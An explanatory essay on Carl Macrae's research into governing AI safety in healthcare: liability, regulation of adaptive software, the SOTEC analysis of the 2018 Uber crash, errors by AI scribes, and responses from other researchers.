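Macrae wanted open data to support "accountability and learning", but the two often conflict. An investigator learns most from people who admit that they were tired or hurried, or that they had stopped checking the software's output. Those people have good reason to keep quiet if they could be fired or sued for admitting it. A supplier that finds a fault in its model has similar reasons.

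English law separates safety investigations from decisions about fault. HSSIB does not determine blame or liability, and the Health and Care Act 2022 prohibits it from disclosing what witnesses tell it, except in limited circumstances. Courts and professional regulators decide who was at fault, using their own evidence. The drawback is that patients and families may feel that an official body knows what happened and will not tell them everything.

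Uncertainty about the law probably makes people more guarded. Browne Jacobson reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents across all groups called the legal framework for liability insufficient or saw significant gaps in it. A doctor who cannot tell whether she, the hospital or the supplier would be liable has little reason to volunteer information. The National Commission wants clearer responsibilities, with contracts that state what the manufacturer and the provider must each do, and access to redress for patients.

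It also recommends fines for manufacturers that fail to meet legal requirements. Fines encourage disclosure if they punish concealing a serious incident, but discourage it if they follow automatically from reporting one. Searchable public records could similarly penalise the manufacturers whose customers report most diligently, unless the records also show how widely hospitals use each device. A device with forty reported incidents may be more dangerous than one with four, or it may have more users or more conscientious ones.

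Event recorders would help somewhat, since they keep a record even when people are afraid to talk. But companies decide what their products log, and if they expect the record to be used mainly against them, they will be tempted to store as little as the law allows.

### Rules for software that changes

Traditional approval depends on the product on sale being the one the regulator assessed. This is not the case for an adaptive algorithm, or for a fixed model that its developer retrains every few months. If every change needs a new approval, hospitals may go on using an outdated model while they wait, but without any new approvals the original one soon means little. Macrae said that governance would have to be flexible and learn from experience, but he did not say how.

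The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed answer, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the FDA authority to approve these plans in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024. A developer submits the plan with the device, describing the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the agreed method. Changes outside the plan may need a fresh review.

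For the skin model, a plan might allow retraining every three months on new photographs, as long as each version still finds at least 95% of the melanomas in a fixed set of test images. It would not allow the developer to offer the model for use on children. This approach works well for planned updates but is harder to apply to an algorithm that learns continuously, because the developer must set limits in advance on behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

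A new version could also pass the test on melanomas but raise so many false alarms that it overloads the clinic. The plan would rule out such a version only if it also limited false alarms, and the right limit differs between clinics. Hospitals therefore need to know about a change before they receive it, and may need to revise their own safety cases.

The UK is moving in the same direction. The National Commission found that the current framework does not easily allow the regular updates that models need, and it wants the MHRA to create ways of authorising changes in advance. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) also recommends clear guidance on change control plans. It reports on the second phase of AI Airlock, a scheme for trying out AI products under the regulator's supervision and finding gaps in the rules. The third phase, which opened for applications in October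 2026, will concentrate on monitoring devices after they go on sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). AI Airlock is a modest version of the governance Macrae described, in which regulators run trials and revise their rules based on the results.

### Who does the work, and who pays

Macrae said that healthcare needed institutions and specialists with enough "expertise and resources", but did not estimate the cost. When the Regulatory Horizons Council, an earlier advisory body, asked the government to commit long-term funding so that the MHRA could regulate medical AI, ministers accepted the idea only "in principle" (UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*).

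Hospitals would bear much of the expense, because they would have to test each tool on their own patients, keep logs, follow up supposedly healthy people and give clinicians time to practise without the software. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the National Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed. The Commission proposes a toolkit for judging readiness and a shared collection of hospitals' approaches and risk controls, which should save some duplicated effort. A hospital could adopt another's test plan and list of hazards, but its own staff would still have to run the tests and check whether its clinics could cope with the results.

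## How Macrae and others have used the argument

Macrae ended the 2019 viewpoint by advising healthcare to learn from the self-driving car industry, which had already had fatal accidents. He cited the preliminary report on one of them, the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. That year the Wellcome Trust awarded him a grant to study how healthcare should govern AI safety and adapt its rules over time, according to Nottingham University Business School's *Governing artificial intelligence safety in healthcare*. Wellcome also funded a much longer paper in which he used the crash to work out what sociotechnical risk consists of.

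### The Uber crash

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 public reports on the crash. Eighteen came from the federal investigation, seven from Uber and 23 from the press. He labelled everything in them that seemed to have contributed to it, grouped the labels into broader patterns and compared the patterns with existing theories of accidents.

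Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a marked crossing. The car was driving itself, with one human operator on board to take over if it failed.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The software detected Herzberg. It kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch cut it off from the record of her earlier movement |
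| 1.5 seconds before | It classed her as "other", treated her as a stationary object and adjusted the car's course slightly |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classed her as a bicycle and registered an emergency, but a built-in rule delayed any response by one second |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended and an alarm sounded for the operator. The car did not brake, because Uber had designed it not to make an emergency stop once a crash was imminent |
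| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

The car was travelling at 39 mph, or about 17 metres a second, when it hit Herzberg. The police calculated that she needed to walk another 2.1 feet to clear it.

Uber used the one-second delay because its software produced many false alarms. According to a press report that Macrae cites, the cars braked and swerved so often that one operator suffered a mild concussion. Like the developers of a skin-cancer model, Uber had to choose between too many false alarms and too many missed dangers. It chose fewer false alarms and relied on the operator to deal with whatever the software missed.

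The operator heard nothing until 0.2 seconds before the impact. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it did not routinely check whether the remaining operator was watching the road. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, which would probably have prevented the fatal collision, but the system was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

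### Five domains of risk

Macrae sorted these failures and others into 24 patterns in five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The framework is called SOTEC, after the domains' initials.

Technological risks come from what the equipment can and cannot do. Uber's software, for instance, did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian in the road might be trying to cross. Structural risks come from how a system's parts depend on one another, which can let a small failure spread. Because the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, it could not predict her path and so took no early action. The built-in delay then used up most of the remaining time.

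Organisational risks lie in staffing, supervision and management. Uber had removed the second operator, and it had no safety management system and nobody whose main job was the safety of its road tests. Arizona barely regulated the tests.

Epistemic risks concern what people know about how a system fails, and how fast they learn. Operators regularly met pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings, and Uber trained them to watch for these pedestrians, yet its software still handled them poorly. Staff reportedly took several days to review serious near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement. A few days before the crash, a worried manager advised colleagues, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

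Cultural risks come from shared values and beliefs. Uber's managers reportedly focused heavily on how many miles the cars drove themselves, which was a poor measure of how well the cars drove. In November 2017 the managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later engineers removed emergency braking from the software. The stated reason was safety, since sudden stops can surprise other drivers. Staff who thought the cars were dangerous had no authority to halt the tests.

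The domains overlap a great deal. The one-second delay appears in three of them: as a structural feature that let a hazard grow, as a technical feature that made the car less responsive, and as an organisational failure because nothing alerted the operator during the delay. An investigator can use SOTEC as a list of places to look, but counting the patterns in a system would not measure how dangerous it is.

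The evidence is also uneven. Federal investigators documented the software's behaviour in detail, but much of the evidence about Uber's culture comes from press interviews that current and former staff gave after the fatal crash. A single crash cannot show which of the 24 patterns mattered most. Other companies may have had several of them and avoided a similar crash by luck. Macrae calls the framework provisional and says it needs testing in other fields, including healthcare.

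Macrae gives the medical example of a model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk. Those patients had done better in the training data, but only because the hospital always sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who followed the model and sent them home would have removed the treatment that made them look safe. Macrae classifies this as a technological risk, though the error came from ignoring how the hospital worked, which was the point he had made in 2019.

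The paper's most useful new idea is that organisations should not run an AI system on a larger scale than they can learn from. Uber's cars, for example, were producing near misses faster than its staff could study them. Macrae also expands his earlier proposals, arguing that event recorders should capture minor disruptions as well as accidents and that safety specialists should have the power to stop operations.

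### Interviews about healthcare

Macrae (2024) next applied SOTEC to medical AI in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*. He interviewed 40 people involved in developing, managing or regulating medical AI and used template analysis, in which a researcher starts with a set of categories and revises them while working through the interviews.

The main change to the framework is that each domain now covers sources of resilience as well as risk. Resilience here means the ability to notice trouble and adapt before it does harm. The second operator in Uber's cars had been a source of resilience, because one person could watch the road while the other watched the software. This change makes SOTEC more practical for a hospital, which needs to know what to strengthen as well as what could go wrong.

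Interviews suit this purpose because the people who build and regulate these systems know about problems that are never reported in journals. But interviews cannot show how often a problem occurs or whether a safeguard works. Because Macrae started from SOTEC, he was more likely to find risks that fit its five domains, so the study is better evidence that the framework is usable in healthcare than that it is complete. In his 2019 research programme, he had also called for studies of what patients and the public think, which interviews with developers, managers and regulators cannot show.

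### When AI harms a patient

In *What happens when 'AI kills a patient'?* (2026), published in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, Macrae considers how health services would respond to a disaster of their own. He asks how they would detect that AI had contributed to harm, how the organisations involved would share what they knew, who would investigate and how, and who would be accountable for making improvements.

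Macrae's main example is the AI scribe, which drafts clinicians' notes. NHS England wants hospitals to adopt scribes "at pace", and the government has suggested that using them in every emergency department in England could create capacity for more than 9,000 extra patients a day. The language models behind them sometimes leave out important information or invent a diagnosis. Clinicians are supposed to check each draft, but people get worse at repetitive checking, and a false statement in fluent medical prose is hard to spot. Once an error is in the record, the next clinician will probably treat it as fact. Macrae worries that, in the long term, such errors will accumulate until nobody can rely on medical records.

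Whether that happens depends partly on how scribes compare with clinicians, who also forget things and write them down wrongly. A scribe could make some errors and still improve the average record. But one faulty update could introduce the same error in many hospitals at once.

The article keeps the core of the 2019 argument, that investigators should examine the whole sociotechnical system, with data recorders to help them and agreements that let people share information. But the emphasis has moved to what happens after a tool enters use. In 2019 Macrae asked for a published safety case before any patient was exposed. Now he describes deployment as the beginning of safety assurance and wants continuous monitoring, because waiting for staff to report incidents would miss too much. He also gives much more attention to accountability, and warns against making frontline clinicians "liability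 sinks", who take the blame for faults that developers, managers and regulators helped to cause.

Scribes also make it harder to investigate a failure by rerunning the model. A language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so investigators who rerun it may get a perfect note and learn nothing about the faulty one. The hospital would need to have kept the original draft and the clinician's edits. If it also kept the audio, investigators could run the model on it many times and estimate how often the error occurs.

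Macrae concluded from Uber that operations should not outgrow the capacity to learn from them, a principle that applies directly to a fast roll-out. Suppose a hospital's scribes draft 10,000 notes a week, one note in 1,000 contains a dangerous error the clinician missed, and staff audit 200 notes chosen at random. Ten dangerous errors enter the records each week, but the auditors will find one only about every five weeks, after roughly 50 have gone in. If the hospital had started with 2,000 notes a week and the same audit, about ten would have gone in by then, but clinicians would have to write the other 8,000 notes a week themselves for longer.

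Hospitals can prepare by turning Macrae's questions into a checklist. The online guide *AI Safety Challenges & Capabilities*, which refers readers to SOTEC, breaks the question about detection into smaller ones, such as who will coordinate continuous monitoring and how an organisation will define its indicators of risk.

### A reply from Saskatchewan

In August 2026, three doctors and researchers in Canada responded to the article in *After harm involving AI* (Johnston, Adams and Kalra, 2026). They agree that investigators should study the technology and the clinicians together. They propose adapting the London Protocol, an existing method in which investigators follow a patient's journey through care and use it as a "window on the system". Investigators would try to reconstruct what the clinicians saw at the time and how the AI's output affected their decisions.

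They also point out that investigators do not normally need complete access to a clinician's thinking, and conclude that investigators need not examine every computation in an AI system either. This is very close to Macrae's 2019 remark about doctors' neurons, but the letter does not cite that paper. A shared background may explain the resemblance, since Charles Vincent, the lead author of the revised London Protocol, made the case for independent safety investigations with Macrae.

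Johnston and colleagues call for fewer new measures than Macrae does. They accept that AI may require new duties to keep logs and give investigators access to them, but they see no need for a separate response to harm. Macrae would also build on existing schemes, but he wants specialised roles and institutions as well, for risks that AI spreads across a whole health system. Johnston and colleagues' approach seems sufficient when a single patient is known to have been harmed. It is less helpful when an AI scribe occasionally drops an allergy from the notes at fifty hospitals, because nobody reconstructs a patient's journey until they suspect that something went wrong. Finding that pattern requires someone to monitor many patients at once.

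### Similar arguments in 2020

Other researchers reached similar conclusions soon after the 2019 viewpoint, also without citing it. Habli, Lawton and Porter submitted *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) about a month after Macrae's article appeared online. An earlier review of safety cases by Mark Sujan, Ibrahim Habli and others influenced Macrae's 2019 proposal on the subject, which cites it.

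Habli and colleagues discuss the AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis that researchers at Imperial College London had tested only on past records. It reads 48 items from a patient's record and, for each four-hour period, recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Some fluid losses never appear in the electronic record, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

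The article mainly adds a philosophical account of blame. On a traditional view, people are morally responsible for a decision only if they controlled it and understood it well enough. A doctor who accepts the system's recommendation controls the final choice but not how the system reached its advice, and may not be able to find out how it did so. Habli and colleagues see a dilemma. If doctors work out the right treatment themselves, the system adds little, and if they accept its advice blindly, they can hardly be held responsible for the decision.

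That leaves out a middle option, in which a doctor decides first and then looks at the system's advice, spending extra time only when the two disagree. This would preserve most of the doctor's responsibility and could still catch mistakes, but it would save no time, and saving time is often why hospitals buy such systems.

Habli and colleagues also argue that developers and hospitals should keep revising a safety case with evidence from real use. Clinicians change how they work when a new tool arrives, which can invalidate the assumptions written into the case before use. Macrae's 2026 article comes close to the same position.

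Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) worked through a hypothetical case in more practical detail in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. They imagined an intensive care pump that learns how much insulin a patient needs and adjusts the dose itself. With an anaesthetist, a nurse and a pharmacist, they mapped how staff currently give such drugs and where the pump could go wrong. They also interviewed ten other clinicians.

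They found that safe care sometimes depends on staff breaking the rules. Nurses occasionally give a drug before a doctor has prescribed it and get the prescription afterwards, depending on how risky the drug is and how urgently the patient needs it. A pump that would not start without an electronic prescription would enforce the protocol but could delay treatment. The researchers suggest a manual override, with reminders to the doctor to complete the prescription. A developer who had read only the hospital's written procedures would not know that staff needed an override.

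They also develop Macrae's point about handing a case back to a clinician. A pump that is losing control of a patient's blood sugar has to hand over early enough and to the right person, with a history of its actions and a forecast of what will happen next. Drivers can need up to eight seconds to regain full control of an automated car, according to research they cite, but Uber's operator had 0.2 seconds.

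Another experiment they describe makes the worry about deskilling more specific. Researchers put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much of the flying was automated. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If clinicians are similar, a hospital that tests only whether a doctor can still perform a procedure could miss that the doctor has become worse at judging when something is wrong.

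### Testing the argument

Sujan and colleagues complained that researchers mostly tested AI on narrow tasks and neglected its effect on the service around it. Choudhury, Renjilian and Asan (2020) found the same in geriatric care. In *Use of machine learning in geriatric clinical care for chronic diseases*, they reviewed 35 studies of machine learning for older patients, and none had integrated its model into clinical work. Such studies can show that a model recognises Alzheimer's disease on a scan, but not how a clinic uses the result.

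Direct evidence about harm was just as scarce. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* cited a review of 17 studies of healthcare chatbots, only one of which reported patient safety outcomes. A larger review, *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Safety Outcomes*, covered 53 studies that reported them. Most found improvements, and a model's performance on technical measures did not reliably indicate its effect on safety. That fits Macrae's view that safety does not depend on the algorithm alone. But the studies covered 38 types of system, so differences between the tasks could explain the mismatch as well as differences between the organisations using the systems.

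Rehearsing an investigation is another way to test Macrae's proposals before a patient is harmed. The University of York's *Autonomous incidents* describes a project to invent a major failure, such as an AI system that misses diagnoses in several patients' scans, and simulate the whole investigation. The researchers are developing the scenario with the Care Quality Commission and plan to involve hospitals and technology companies. An exercise like this could show that the supplier never kept the right logs, or that nobody at the hospital knows whom to call. It will reveal less about whether people would speak openly after a real death, when their jobs might depend on what they said.
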